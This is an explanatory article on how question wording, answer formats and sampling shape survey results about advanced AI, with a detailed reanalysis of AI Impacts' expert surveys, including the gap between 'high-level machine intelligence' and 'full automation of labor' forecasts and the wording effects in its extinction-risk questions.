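# Framing effects and forced binaries in surveys of attitudes toward advanced AI

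## How the wording and format of a question shape the answer

A framing effect is a difference in survey answers caused by how a question is put, when its substance is the same or nearly the same. Framing effects matter in surveys about advanced AI because governments and companies use the results as evidence of what people want from the technology and how dangerous they think it is. Tahaei, Wilkinson and colleagues note in *Surveys Considered Harmful?* (2024) that US government strategy documents on AI often cite survey results, and that public surveys influence the plans of the AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI. Surveys of both AI researchers and the general public have produced results that are hard to reconcile. AI Impacts, a group that surveys researchers about the future of their field, got median forecasts decades apart from two descriptions of nearly the same event. In 2025 the polling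 organisations Ipsos and Pew Research Center published quite different pictures of American opinion about AI. Survey methodologists have studied such discrepancies since at least the 1940s, mostly in questions about politics, work and crime.

Researchers study the effects of question wording and format mainly through split-ballot experiments, which give randomly chosen groups different versions of a question. Because the groups are random, they should hold about the same mix of opinions, so researchers can attribute any gap larger than chance would produce to the version. They can check answers about wages against payroll records, but no record shows whether a person really thinks a technology is good for the world. As Kalton and Schuman (1982) point out in *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses*, split-ballot research on opinions therefore tests whether answers are consistent and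 usually cannot identify the better of two wordings. The size of the gap is still a rough guide to how much the answer depends on the wording.

### The four steps of answering

*Question and Questionnaire Design* (Krosnick and Presser, 2009) describes four steps in answering a survey question, on which survey researchers broadly agree. A respondent interprets the question, searches memory for relevant information, combines what comes to mind into a judgement, and then fits that judgement to one of the answers on offer.

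Respondents misunderstand questions more often than one might expect. Kalton and Schuman recount a study of questions about television in which only 1 of 246 respondents knew how to work out the "proportion" of their viewing time that went on news. Opinion questions have the added problem of loaded terms, words that carry a judgement or image beyond what they describe. "Godlike AI" and "highly capable AI" could name the same system, but respondents are likely to picture different things when they read them, and people who picture different things are in effect answering different questions.

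At the second step, people usually use what comes to mind first instead of searching everything they know, and some of what comes to mind is supplied by the questionnaire. Kalton and Schuman describe two pairs of questions, one on abortion and one on driving standards. In both pairs, answers to the general question depended on whether the more specific question came first, while answers to the specific question stayed the same in either order.

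People with a settled view mostly have to retrieve it, while people without one have to form a judgement on the spot from the wording, the examples in the question and their general feelings about, say, government or big companies. An answer from someone who had no view before being asked is called a non-attitude. Whether a question describes the same consequences as gains or as losses also matters when people are forming a judgement.

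How respondents give their answer depends on the question's format. An open question lets them answer in their own words, and a closed question offers a list of answers or a scale. A forced choice is a closed question with a few fixed options, often two, and no middle option, "neither" or "don't know". A middle option is an answer between the two sides, such as "equally" or "about right". Answers to agree-or-disagree questions are also distorted by acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever its content. Respondents may also edit an answer before giving it. In a demand effect, they guess what the questioner hopes to hear and say that.

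Not everyone takes all four steps with care. Krosnick and Presser use the word "satisficing" for settling on an answer that is good enough. In the weak form, a respondent takes the first option that seems acceptable. In the strong form, the respondent skips recall and judgement and looks to the wording for an answer that would be easy to defend. Satisficing is more likely when the question is hard, or when the respondent has little practice in thinking about the subject or doesn't much care. Tourangeau, who did much to develop the four-step model, accepts in *The survey response process from a cognitive viewpoint* (2018) that it neglected motives and social pressures of this kind, and he treats the work on satisficing as a useful supplement.

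### Forbidding, allowing and the disease problem

The oldest of the well-known wording experiments dates from 1941, when Donald Rugg compared two questions about speeches against democracy. According to Klein, Ratliff and colleagues in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, 62% of respondents said no when asked whether the United States should allow such speeches, but only 46% said yes when asked whether it should forbid them. Not allowing something and forbidding it are the same in practice, yet changing the verb moved the result by 16 percentage points and turned a majority against free speech into a minority. *Forbid/Allow Asymmetry in Persuasion* reports the same experiment as 75% against 54%, apparently because those figures leave out people with no opinion, so the size of a framing effect can also depend on how the analyst treats the undecided.

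Holleman (1999), in *The Nature of the Forbid/Allow Asymmetry*, studied questions about the environment and ethnic groups and found that "forbid" and "allow" measure the same attitude. The answers differ because of how people express that attitude on the answer scale, the fourth step in answering a question. "Forbid" is a strong word, and someone who mildly dislikes something may say no both to forbidding it and to allowing it. Polls on banning and on permitting an AI system could therefore give different results even if no respondent was confused about the system.

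Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, varied how the outcomes were described. Respondents imagined that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people. In the first version, one programme would save 200 people for certain, and the other gave a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. The expected number of survivors is 200 either way. Of 152 respondents, 72% chose the certain option. The second version described the same programmes to another group in terms of deaths. Under one, 400 people would die for certain, and under the other there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. In this group, 78% chose the gamble. The two versions are equivalent only if "200 will be saved" means exactly 200. A reader who takes it as "at least 200" has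 some reason to answer them differently. Similar objections apply to almost every framing experiment, because few rewordings preserve the meaning perfectly.

Klein and colleagues retested 13 psychological effects with 6,344 participants in 36 samples, some in laboratories and some online. Ten of the effects held up consistently, including those from Rugg's question and the disease problem. Differences between the samples, such as whether they were from the US or elsewhere, mostly did not predict the size of an effect.

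### Agreeing with both sides

In a split-ballot experiment, Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser gave each respondent one of two opposite statements. The first was that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime and lawlessness, and the second was that social conditions are more to blame than individuals. Anyone who agrees with the first should disagree with the second, so the two shares should match. But according to Kalton and Schuman, 59.6% agreed with the first statement and only 43.2% disagreed with the second. People who blame individuals and society equally cannot explain this gap, because they should disagree with both statements, which would make the second figure higher than the first.

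In ten studies pooled by Krosnick and Presser, 52% of people agreed with an assertion while 42% disagreed with its opposite. In seven studies that put both a statement and its reversal to the same people, 22% agreed with both and 10% disagreed with both. Krosnick and Presser put the average effect of acquiescence at about ten percentage points, and find it more common among people with less education, on harder questions, and late in long questionnaires. Across eight further studies, an average of 14% more people expressed a view when asked to agree or disagree with it than when asked to choose between it and a competing view. A forced choice between two stated positions therefore has an advantage over the agree/disagree form. Krosnick and Presser recommend avoiding agree/disagree and yes/no questions altogether, and prefer a scale that shows the whole range of attitudes.

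### Opinions about laws that do not exist

Around 1980 George Bishop, a political scientist at the University of Cincinnati, asked people whether the government should repeal the Public Affairs Act of 1975, which did not exist. About a third of respondents gave a firm opinion, according to *Vanity Fair* (2019), a notice the university published after Bishop's death. Schuman and Presser found that 30% gave opinions on two real proposals so obscure that hardly anyone could have known of them. When they added an explicit "no opinion" option, the share fell to 10% or less. In *Opinions on Fictitious Issues*, Bishop, Tuchfarber and Oldendick (1986) ran a split-ballot experiment with three invented issues and attributed much of the effect to pressure to answer, created by the form of the question and by how interviewers handle a "don't know".

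These answers are not random. Sturgis and Smith (2010), in *Fictitious issues revisited*, repeated the exercise in Britain and found that people who said they were interested in politics were more likely to offer an opinion on a non-existent policy, while people who knew more about politics were somewhat less likely to. Respondents seem to guess what the unfamiliar policy probably is, then answer sincerely based on that guess and their party loyalties. Their answers therefore carry information about them, but not about the policy.

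Always offering "don't know", the obvious remedy, can let people who do have a view avoid stating it. Krosnick and Presser describe a study of attitudes to nuclear power stations in which 15% chose "don't know" on a first question that offered it. Only 3% and 4% failed to answer two later questions that did not. The later answers were mostly meaningful, because they predicted how the same people voted in a referendum on nuclear power some months afterwards. *The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality*, which draws on nine experiments, found that the option appealed most to respondents with the least education and to those who put little effort into answering. However, nuclear power was a live issue with a vote coming, unlike the invented laws. Survey-makers have to find out which case a given AI question resembles.

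Asking people first whether they have an opinion can turn a headline majority into a plurality. Schuman and Presser found that such a question typically raised the share of "don't know" answers by 20 to 25 percentage points, while the balance among those who still answered mostly stayed the same. Suppose a poll without this question shows 60% for a measure and 40% against. If a quarter of each side drops out, the result is 45% for, 30% against and 25% with no opinion. The ratio is still three to two, but the measure no longer has majority support.

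### What a list of answers leaves out

A closed question also limits the subjects that respondents bring up. Schuman and Presser asked some people to choose what they most wanted in a job from a list of five items, and asked others the same question without a list. Of those given the list, 59.1% chose important work that gives a feeling of accomplishment and 17.2% chose chances for advancement. Without the list, 21.3% gave the nearest equivalent to the first and 1.8% named advancement. Nearly 60% of the open answers were not on the list, with many people naming pleasant work or good conditions. Krosnick and Presser report that adding "other" to a list seldom solves the problem, because respondents tend to keep to the answers in front of them. However, Schuman and Presser also found indirect evidence that well-constructed lists sometimes sort people more accurately than their own words do.

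Even numerical answers depend on how the options are presented. Kalton and Schuman describe an experiment on family income in which interviewers went through a series of dollar amounts, asking each time whether the family earned more. When they began at $5,000 and worked up until the respondent said no, 37.5% reported $15,000 or more. When they began at $25,000 and worked down until the respondent said yes, the share was 63.7%. Most people know roughly what their family earns, but they have much less to go on when asked what year a future technology will arrive.

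### Why two options lose information

Offering a middle option increased neutral answers by 10 to 20 percentage points in Presser and Schuman's experiments and by 15 to 49 points in a series by Kalton and colleagues. Presser and Schuman found that the additional neutral respondents came proportionately from the two sides, which would leave the balance between the sides unchanged. But the balance did change in two of the three comparable experiments by Kalton's group. Researchers therefore can't assume that a forced choice gives the right ratio between the two sides and only hides the neutral respondents.

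A question that offers only two answers can hide a large middle group. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law et al., 2025) cites a survey by the UK's Office for National Statistics in which 28% of adults thought AI had more risks than benefits, 14% thought it had more benefits than risks, and 43% thought the two were equal. If the survey had offered only the first two answers, and everyone else had split in the same ratio, it would have reported that two thirds of British adults saw more risks than benefits.

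Strength of feeling disappears too. In an invented example, two towns, each with 100 people, consider whether a new technology should go ahead.

| Opinion | Town A | Town B |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly in favour | 6 | 46 |
| Weakly in favour | 36 | 8 |
| Neither | 24 | 0 |
| Weakly opposed | 6 | 40 |
| Strongly opposed | 28 | 6 |

In Town A, 42 people favour the technology, 34 oppose it and 24 are in the middle. If a pollster offers only "favour" and "oppose", and the middle group splits evenly, the result is 54 to 46 in favour, and the headline is that a majority wants the technology. If the pollster offers all five answers and reports strong feelings, opponents outnumber supporters by 28 to 6. Scoring the answers from +2 to −2 gives an average of −0.14, slightly against. The headline is now that the town leans toward opposition, though no one's opinion has changed. The two-option question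 also gives 54 to 46 in Town B, where strong supporters outnumber strong opponents by 46 to 6.

The arithmetic behind this is simple. Write *s* for the share strongly in favour, *w* for the share weakly in favour, *n* for the share who favour neither side, and *q* for the fraction of that last group who pick "favour" when they have to pick something. The two-option result is

$$F = s + w + qn.$$

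The pollster observes only *F*, and many combinations of the other four quantities can produce the same value. Wording can also change *q* more easily than the other quantities. In Town A, if a slightly more alarming question leads three quarters of the undecided to choose "oppose", the result becomes 48 to 52.

Survey researchers sometimes have reason to leave out a middle option, since it may let people who lean one way avoid working out which. *Middle alternatives revisited* also examines the suspicion that some people answer "neither" to avoid saying "I don't know". Krosnick and Presser call the evidence for the first reason mixed. They give more weight to a study in which adding midpoints made answers more reliable and more valid, and people who weren't offered a midpoint chose at random between the moderate answers on either side of it. In another study, six-point scales had a reliability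 of 0.83, which dropped to 0.71 when the researcher collapsed the same answers into two categories. Krosnick and Presser conclude that seven points are probably best in many cases.

### Who answers, and how much is chance

Even a perfectly worded question gives a wrong result if the people who answer it don't resemble the population. In a probability sample, every member of the population has a known, nonzero chance of being selected. An opt-in panel consists of people who have signed up to take surveys, and the pollster uses quotas or weights to make them resemble the population in traits such as age and sex. Of 112 studies of public opinion on AI in a database that Dreksler and colleagues analyse, 18% used probability samples, 39% used quotas or similar adjustments, and 43% recruited people online with no quotas or adjustments. The word "representative" does little to distinguish these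 methods. Tahaei and colleagues reviewed 44 papers with public surveys on AI, found that 14 claimed representative samples, and judged that the papers used the term inconsistently.

Even a well-drawn sample suffers from self-selection, because people decide for themselves whether to take part. Non-response bias is the error that arises when those who do not answer differ from those who do. Let *m* be the share of invited people who do not answer, *y*<sub>r</sub> the average answer of those who respond, and *y*<sub>m</sub> the average that the others would have given. The true average is (1 − *m*)*y*<sub>r</sub> + *m* *y*<sub>m</sub>. Subtracting it from what the survey reports, *y*<sub>r</sub>, leaves

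$$\text{bias} = m\,(y_r - y_m).$$

If 80% of the people invited to a survey do not reply, and 50% of those who reply are worried about something compared with 40% of those who don't, the survey result is 50% but the true figure is 42%. The bias is the nonresponse rate multiplied by the difference between the two groups, or 0.8 × 10 = 8 points. It does not depend on sample size, so a bigger survey with the same response rate is just as wrong. A low response rate causes no bias if the two groups think alike, but there is no way to tell from the survey alone whether they do. Weighting by age or profession removes only the part of the difference associated with those characteristics.

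Split-ballot experiments partly escape this problem. Both groups come from the same pool of willing people, so a gap between them is a real effect of wording among those people, even if neither group's percentage matches the population. What remains is chance. For two groups of sizes *n*₁ and *n*₂ with shares *p*₁ and *p*₂, the 95% margin of error on the difference is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1}+\frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n_2}}.$$

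A poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 points on a share near 50%. If the poll splits them into two groups of 500, one for each wording, the margin of error on the difference between the groups is about 6 points. A 4-point gap between wordings may well be noise, but a gap as large as Rugg's is very unlikely to be.

### Unfamiliar and hypothetical subjects

Wording probably affects answers more when the subject is future AI, because people who have never thought about a question have no existing judgement to recall and so rely on the wording itself. Bishop and colleagues found some evidence of this in their experiments with "no opinion" filters. According to Kalton and Schuman's summary, the filter had a much smaller effect than usual on a very familiar topic and a much larger one on an unfamiliar topic. Questions about AI also cover a wide range of technologies, from chatbots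 to facial recognition, and Dreksler and colleagues observe that many surveys assume respondents are familiar with AI without checking.

Hypothetical questions add another difficulty. Respondents asked whether machines more capable than people would be good or bad must first decide who controls the machines, how soon they arrive and what safeguards exist. Each respondent makes their own assumptions if the question omits these details, but if it specifies them, people are partly judging the survey-maker's choices. Daily use of an AI assistant may firm up people's views about assistants, but it gives them little direct experience of a system far more capable than any human.

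The sizes of the classic effects do not transfer directly to surveys about AI. Many of them come from interviews, whereas 91% of the studies in Dreksler and colleagues' database with information on how they were run took place online, with no interviewer waiting for an answer. The effect of option order also differs, since Krosnick and Presser report that people tend to favour early options when they read a list of distinct alternatives and late ones when they hear it. Not every change of label matters. In a 2018 survey that Dreksler and colleagues cite, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe found little difference in the answers whether they referred to AI, robots, or both. But they asked which existing applications use the technology, so their finding does not establish whether a label changes what people hope for or fear.

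## AI Impacts' researcher survey: two wordings, forecasts decades apart

AI Impacts builds split-ballot experiments into its Expert Survey on Progress in AI, a survey of researchers who have recently published at leading AI conferences. It assigns most questions at random to a fraction of the respondents. The results show how much wording affects the answers even of people who work on the technology. AI Impacts ran the survey in 2016, 2022 and October 2023 with almost identical questions. In 2023, 2,778 researchers took part, 15% of those it could reach. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report the 2022 and 2023 results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, which the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published in October 2025.

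### Every task or every occupation

Some respondents forecast when "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) would arrive. AI Impacts defined this as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Other respondents forecast "full automation of labor" (FAOL), the point when unaided machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Both groups had to ignore any aspect of work for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as being accepted on a jury. They also had to "think feasibility, not adoption", so a job could count as automatable even if every employer kept its human staff.

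An occupation is either one large task or a collection of smaller ones, so anyone who expects machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people (HLMI) by some date should expect them to manage every occupation (FAOL) by the same date. The forecast for HLMI therefore shouldn't be earlier than the one for FAOL, but in all three editions of the survey, the combined forecast put HLMI more than sixty years before FAOL.

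| Edition | 10% chance of HLMI | 10% chance of FAOL | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL | Gap at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2036 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2050 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2037 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

In 2023, 1,714 people answered the HLMI question and 774 answered the FAOL question. Only 97 and 202 people answered the FAOL question in the two earlier editions, so the shift in its forecast from 2138 to 2164 and then to 2116 may be partly due to chance. (For the 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues give 2138 in their table of results but 2136 in their text.) Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts, which was large and in the same direction in every edition.

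These dates come from a statistical procedure, but the gap is just as plain in the raw answers, which Adamczewski (2024) lists in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, a reanalysis published by AI Impacts. Among respondents asked for the date of a 50% chance, the median answer was 20 years for HLMI and 70 years for FAOL. Among those asked for the probability at 20 years, it was 30% for HLMI and 2% for FAOL. The contrast was even greater in 2016, when the median probability at 20 years was 10% for HLMI and 0.01% for FAOL, according to AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016).

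### Possible explanations for the gap

Grace and colleagues write that they do not know what causes the gap. If HLMI and FAOL are the same event, the gap is a framing effect. But the two groups also received different instructions and answered different questions beforehand, and they may have understood "task" and "occupation" differently.

Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption". A researcher who expected a world war or an economic collapse could therefore give a later date for FAOL without contradiction. A rough calculation suggests that this accounts for little of the gap. If a disruption ruled out automation for the next twenty years, and the questions differed in no other way, the chance of FAOL within twenty years would be the chance of HLMI multiplied by the chance of avoiding a disruption. To get from 30% to 2%,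 the typical respondent would have to put the chance of reaching 2043 without a disruption at only about 1 in 15, and few researchers are likely to be that pessimistic.

The preceding questions may matter more. Before forecasting FAOL, respondents forecast the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought of the hardest job to automate has a concrete obstacle in mind, while someone asked directly about "every task" may picture typical tasks. The 2016 medians fit this explanation. Respondents gave a 50% chance of automating the occupation they had named within 100 years and of reaching FAOL within 90, while the HLMI group said 40 years. However, the median for AI researchers was 50 years, ten years later than the median for HLMI, even though HLMI requires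 machines to be better at every task. The 2023 forecasts also placed the automation of surgeons and AI researchers after HLMI. People seem to give later dates whenever they think about a particular job, even if it isn't the hardest one.

In a preprint of the 2023 results, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) suggest two misreadings that seemed possible when they tested the questions. Respondents may have counted physical work as part of an occupation but not as a task, or they may have estimated when the technology would be adopted, despite the instruction not to. The HLMI definition does cover physical work, and the blogger thezvi stresses in *AI Impacts Survey* that this makes "every task" a very high bar. But respondents don't seem to have regarded manual work as the main obstacle to FAOL. When they named an occupation that would be among the last to be automatable, they most often chose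 one in computing and mathematics (91 answers), followed by the sciences (77). They also expected that in about 17 years a machine would be able to wire a new house, well before HLMI.

The adoption explanation is harder to test. Employers and regulators can take decades to accept a technology, so a respondent who overlooked the instruction could easily have added decades to the date.

There may also be a real difference between tasks and occupations. A job includes deciding what to do next, combining the results and taking responsibility for them, so a machine that could do everything on a list of tasks might still fail at the whole job. A respondent who thought this could put FAOL later without contradiction, but only if they didn't count organising tasks as part of "every task". Even then, 69 years is a long gap if machines already outperform people at all the separate parts.

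Adamczewski treats HLMI and FAOL as two framings of one question, which seems the most reasonable explanation for most of the gap. AI Impacts varied the word "occupation" and the preceding questions together, so how much each contributes is unknown. A further split-ballot experiment could separate their effects by asking half of the HLMI group about the individual occupations first.

AI Impacts has a third way of estimating when human-level AI will arrive. It asks researchers how long they have worked in their area and how much of the distance to human-level performance the area has covered in that time, then projects the same rate of progress forward. In 2023 the median projection was 19 years, close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 years for FAOL. This supports the HLMI date only weakly, because the question is about the tasks studied in one research area. Its wording therefore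 resembles that of the HLMI question, and areas could reach human level long before machines can do everything.

### Naming a year and naming a probability

AI Impacts also randomly assigned each respondent one of two answer formats for the whole survey. In the fixed-probabilities format, respondents said how many years it would take for the chance of HLMI to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. In the fixed-years format, they gave the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. Most other fixed-years questions used 50 years instead of 40. The difference began as a mistake in 2016, and AI Impacts kept it so that the editions would be comparable.

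In both formats, respondents give points on the same curve. A respondent who thinks HLMI has a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years should write "20" in one format and "50%" in the other. The event and the instructions are the same, so comparing the formats is a much cleaner test of framing than comparing HLMI with FAOL.

The difference was still large in 2023. The combined answers of the 875 people in the fixed-probabilities group gave a 50% chance of HLMI within 17 years, or by 2040, while those of the 837 people in the fixed-years group gave 34 years, or 2057. The published date of 2047 is a compromise between the two. The raw medians differed in the same direction. People asked when the chance would reach 50% gave a median of 20 years, while people asked for probabilities gave a median of 30% at 20 years and 50% only at 40 years.

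The fixed-years format also produced later forecasts for other milestones in all three editions. In Adamczewski's example, retail salespeople, the median respondent in the fixed-years group gave a 50% chance that the occupation could be automated by 2043. In the fixed-probabilities group, about 85% expected the chance to reach 50% by then or sooner. AI Impacts had seen the same pattern when it tested many of the questions on paid online workers before the 2016 survey.

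Why this happens is unclear. One possible reason is that the fixed-probabilities format implies the chance will eventually reach 90%. A sceptic can type "never", but has to reject that premise, whereas in the fixed-years format the sceptic can enter 0%. The years listed may also influence answers, as the starting amounts did in the family income experiment that Kalton and Schuman describe. If so, asking about 50, 100 and 200 years would produce different forecasts.

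Grace and colleagues say in their preprint that they don't know which format is more accurate, and they weight the two equally. Earlier surveys of this kind used fixed probabilities. If AI Impacts had used only that format, it would have reported a 50% chance of HLMI by 2040, and its results would not have shown that the other format gives 2057.

### Fitting a curve to three answers

To combine the two formats, AI Impacts has to turn each person's three answers into a full curve showing the chance of arrival by any year. It uses a gamma distribution, which starts at 0% on the day of the survey and rises towards 100%. The chance that the event has happened within *t* years is

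$$F(t)=\frac{1}{\Gamma(k)}\int_0^{t/\theta}u^{k-1}e^{-u}\,du,$$

where *k* sets the shape of the curve, *θ* stretches or shrinks it in time, and Γ(*k*) is a constant that makes the curve level off at 100%. For a respondent who gives the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃ for the times *t*₁, *t*₂ and *t*₃, the fitting procedure finds the values of *k* and *θ* that minimise

$$\big(p_1-F(t_1)\big)^2+\big(p_2-F(t_2)\big)^2+\big(p_3-F(t_3)\big)^2.$$

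A hypothetical respondent, Ana, gives the median HLMI answers from 2023: a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. The best-fitting curve has *k* at about 1.6 and *θ* at about 15.5 years. It gives 9.4%, 50.3% and 89.5% at the three dates, close to her answers.

AI Impacts then averages everyone's curves, year by year. Suppose a second imaginary respondent, Ben, expects everything to take five times as long as Ana does, so he reaches 50% at 100 years. His curve has the same *k* and a *θ* of about 77.5. At 40 years, Ana's curve is at 82% and Ben's is at 18%, so the combined forecast is a 50% chance within 40 years. Averaging Ana's 20 years and Ben's 100 would have given 60 years.

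A good reason to average probabilities instead of dates is that some respondents say an event will never happen, which AI Impacts records as 100 million years. One such answer would make an average of dates meaningless, but in an average of probabilities it only counts as a probability of zero.

A gamma curve has two adjustable numbers, so it usually can't match a respondent's three answers exactly. Adamczewski found that the fit was extremely poor for more than 15% of the responses he examined. One respondent gave an event a 90% chance of happening within 150 years, but the fitted curve put the chance at 99.98%. Such errors can occur because the fitting procedure gives a miss of a few percentage points the same weight everywhere on the curve, even though moving from 90% to nearly 100% turns a likely event into a practically certain one. But the combined forecast barely changed when Adamczewski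 used curves that match all three answers, so the choice of curve doesn't explain why the wordings give such different dates.

How the curves are combined matters more. Adamczewski found that respondents' probabilities for FAOL by 2080 or 2100 formed two large clusters, one near zero and the other near certainty. The average of such answers reaches 50% in 2116, a date that may be nobody's best guess. The narrow band around the published curve can also mislead, because it shows how precisely the survey measures the average, not how much researchers disagree.

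### Four ways of asking about extinction

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) also varied the wording of its questions about catastrophe. Each respondent saw only one of three questions, differing in the cause or period mentioned, about the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Nearly everyone also answered a broader question about the long-run impact of HLMI, dividing 100% among five outcomes from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

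| What respondents gave a probability for | Respondents | Median | Mean | Share answering 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or disempowerment from "future AI advances" | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| The same outcome from "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| The same outcome from "future AI advances", within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
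| An "extremely bad" long-run impact of HLMI | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

Losing control of AI systems is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction; people could also use AI to build weapons, for example. The question about "inability to control" should therefore get the lower probability, but it got the higher one. The means differ by 3.2 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 2.3, so the difference is probably not due to chance. The 2022 survey, which had far fewer respondents, produced the same medians, and its means differed in the same direction (15.7% against 20.5%). Psychologists call this pattern the conjunction fallacy. People often judge a specific scenario to be more likely than the broader event that includes it, perhaps because the details make it easier to imagine.

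The medians make this effect look bigger than it is. A median reaches 10% once half of the respondents answer 10% or more. With the wording "future AI advances", 47% of respondents gave such an answer, and with "inability to control", 51% did. An increase of about four percentage points in that share doubled the median from 5% to 10%.

Adding "within the next 100 years" lowered the mean by 1.8 points, which is within the margin of error of about 2.1. Either respondents think most of the danger falls in this century, or many of them paid little attention to the time limit.

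The question about "extremely bad" outcomes produced a larger discrepancy. It covers disasters other than extinction, and respondents were told to assume that HLMI will exist. Both features should raise the probability, yet the mean was 9%, compared with 14% to 19% for the extinction questions. Different samples can't explain this, because most respondents answered both kinds of question. Someone who is very unsure can answer 50% when asked only about extinction, but has to take those points away from other outcomes when dividing 100% among them all. Some respondents may also have counted permanent disempowerment as only "on balance bad".

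Katja Grace, who leads the survey, defends its methods in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, published in October 2025. She argues that a median of at least 5% is robust because it held across all four questions. This is a fair reading of the medians, but the answers don't establish the probability of literal extinction. Grace acknowledges that it is unclear how much of the figure refers to extinction rather than disempowerment or other disasters, and that some respondents mentioned risks other than extinction in their written comments.

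Another objection is that people who say "5%" may mean something much smaller. In a 2023 study by Ezra Karger and colleagues, one group of college graduates saw examples of very unlikely events, such as the 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and gave their answers in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of the danger from AI were nearly a million times lower than those of people who answered in the usual way. Grace replies that a researcher whose real estimate was 0.0001% would round it to 0% or 1%. She adds that many respondents gave answers well above 5%, which can't all be failed attempts to write a tiny number, and that she knows of only one study that has found the effect. These are reasonable replies, but AI Impacts could test for the effect by giving the lightning example to a random half of its respondents.

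News reports can also distort survey results. IFLScience, a popular science site, described the 5% results as the "mean prediction", but 5% was the median, and the means were about three times as high.

### Quoting a single forecast

Most people who cite the survey's forecasts mention only the earlier date, the one for HLMI. Of 20 works citing the 2023 results that Adamczewski looked at, seven reported a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six gave only HLMI and one gave both. The technology news site VentureBeat likewise based its headline on a 50% chance that AI would beat humans at all tasks within 20 years. Readers of accounts that give only the earlier date would not learn that another group of researchers in the same survey, answering a very similar question, gave a date in the next century.

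Adamczewski proposes merging the HLMI and FAOL answers with equal weight. When he uses median probabilities instead of means, the merged forecast gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He recommends quoting the range from 2048 to 2103 instead of the midpoint, and indicating how much researchers disagree. The middle half of researchers gave probabilities from 1% to 60% for full automation by 2048.

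A merged figure makes it harder to pick the date that suits one's argument. But it averages two sets of answers that contradict each other, and Adamczewski concedes that a purist might call expert opinion on the subject "undefined or unstable". He points out that AI Impacts already merges the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers, which also conflict. Those two formats clearly concern the same event, though, while some respondents may have had good reasons to distinguish HLMI from FAOL. Anyone quoting the survey can avoid the problem by giving both dates with their definitions.

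The two wordings produced closer forecasts for the near future. The combined forecasts gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and of FAOL by 2037, so under either definition researchers in 2023 collectively saw a real possibility of full automation within 15 years. This result depends on averaging, however. When the fixed-years format asked about FAOL within 20 years, the mean answer was 12.3% but the median was only 2%, because a minority gave high probabilities.

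Changes over time are more reliable than the dates themselves, if the wording stays the same. Between 2022 and 2023 the forecast moved 13 years earlier for HLMI and 48 years earlier for FAOL, and tests on the fixed-probabilities answers showed that chance was unlikely to explain either shift. The 2023 survey drew on six publication venues instead of two, but researchers from the original two had very similar views to the full sample. Comparisons with other surveys are riskier. AI Impacts' 2016 definition of HLMI was stricter than those in earlier surveys, partly out of concern that respondents had taken the older definitions to mean a fairly low level of performance. The median date for a 50% chance was 2057, compared with dates between 2035 and 2050 in earlier surveys, and the new definition may account for some or all of the difference.

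Not every change of wording affected the answers. In 2023, half of the people asked about AI safety research saw a definition with an extra example, on reducing bias in AI models. This made no detectable difference to how much priority they thought society should give the research. Of the 1,329 respondents, 70% wanted the research to have more priority. They may already have had views on this question, whereas few people have a ready answer to when machines will have a 50% chance of doing every job.

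All of these forecasts were made in October 2023. AI Impacts ran another edition of the survey in 2024, but in October 2025 it still described the results as "coming soon", and it appears not to have published them since. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that a different panel of experts, surveyed in April and May 2026, had higher expectations of AI's impact than it had nine months earlier.

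## Who takes part in surveys of AI researchers

Random assignment makes answers to the different wordings in AI Impacts' survey comparable, but it can't correct for the people who never took part. In 2023, roughly six out of seven of the researchers AI Impacts emailed did not reply. Critics suspect that people who worry about AI are more willing to take such a survey, which would make the published probabilities of catastrophe too high. AI Impacts thinks any such bias is small.

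### The 162 answers from 2022

In 2022 AI Impacts invited 4,271 researchers and received 738 replies (17%). The most quoted result was a median probability of 10% for extinction or similarly severe disempowerment caused by "human inability to control" advanced AI. Only 162 people answered that question. That is less than 4% of those invited, which makes it look as if nearly every researcher refused to answer.

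Most respondents never saw the question. According to the AI Impacts FAQ, most questions go to a random 5% to 50% of respondents. The 162 people who answered should therefore hold about the same mix of opinions as all 738 respondents, but the smaller sample makes the estimate less precise. For a share near 50%, the 95% margin of error is 7.7 percentage points with 162 answers, and it would have been 3.6 points with 738.

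This defence is weaker for 2022 than for 2023. Grace and colleagues report that 95% of respondents finished the survey in 2023, but only 73% did in 2022. Some of those who left early may have missed the question because they disliked the survey, so the missing answers may not be random. AI Impacts calculated that the 2023 median would stay at 5% even if the few people who dropped out or skipped the question were the least worried of all. Under the same assumption, the true 2022 median would be at about the 31st percentile of the answers given, which could be well below 10%.

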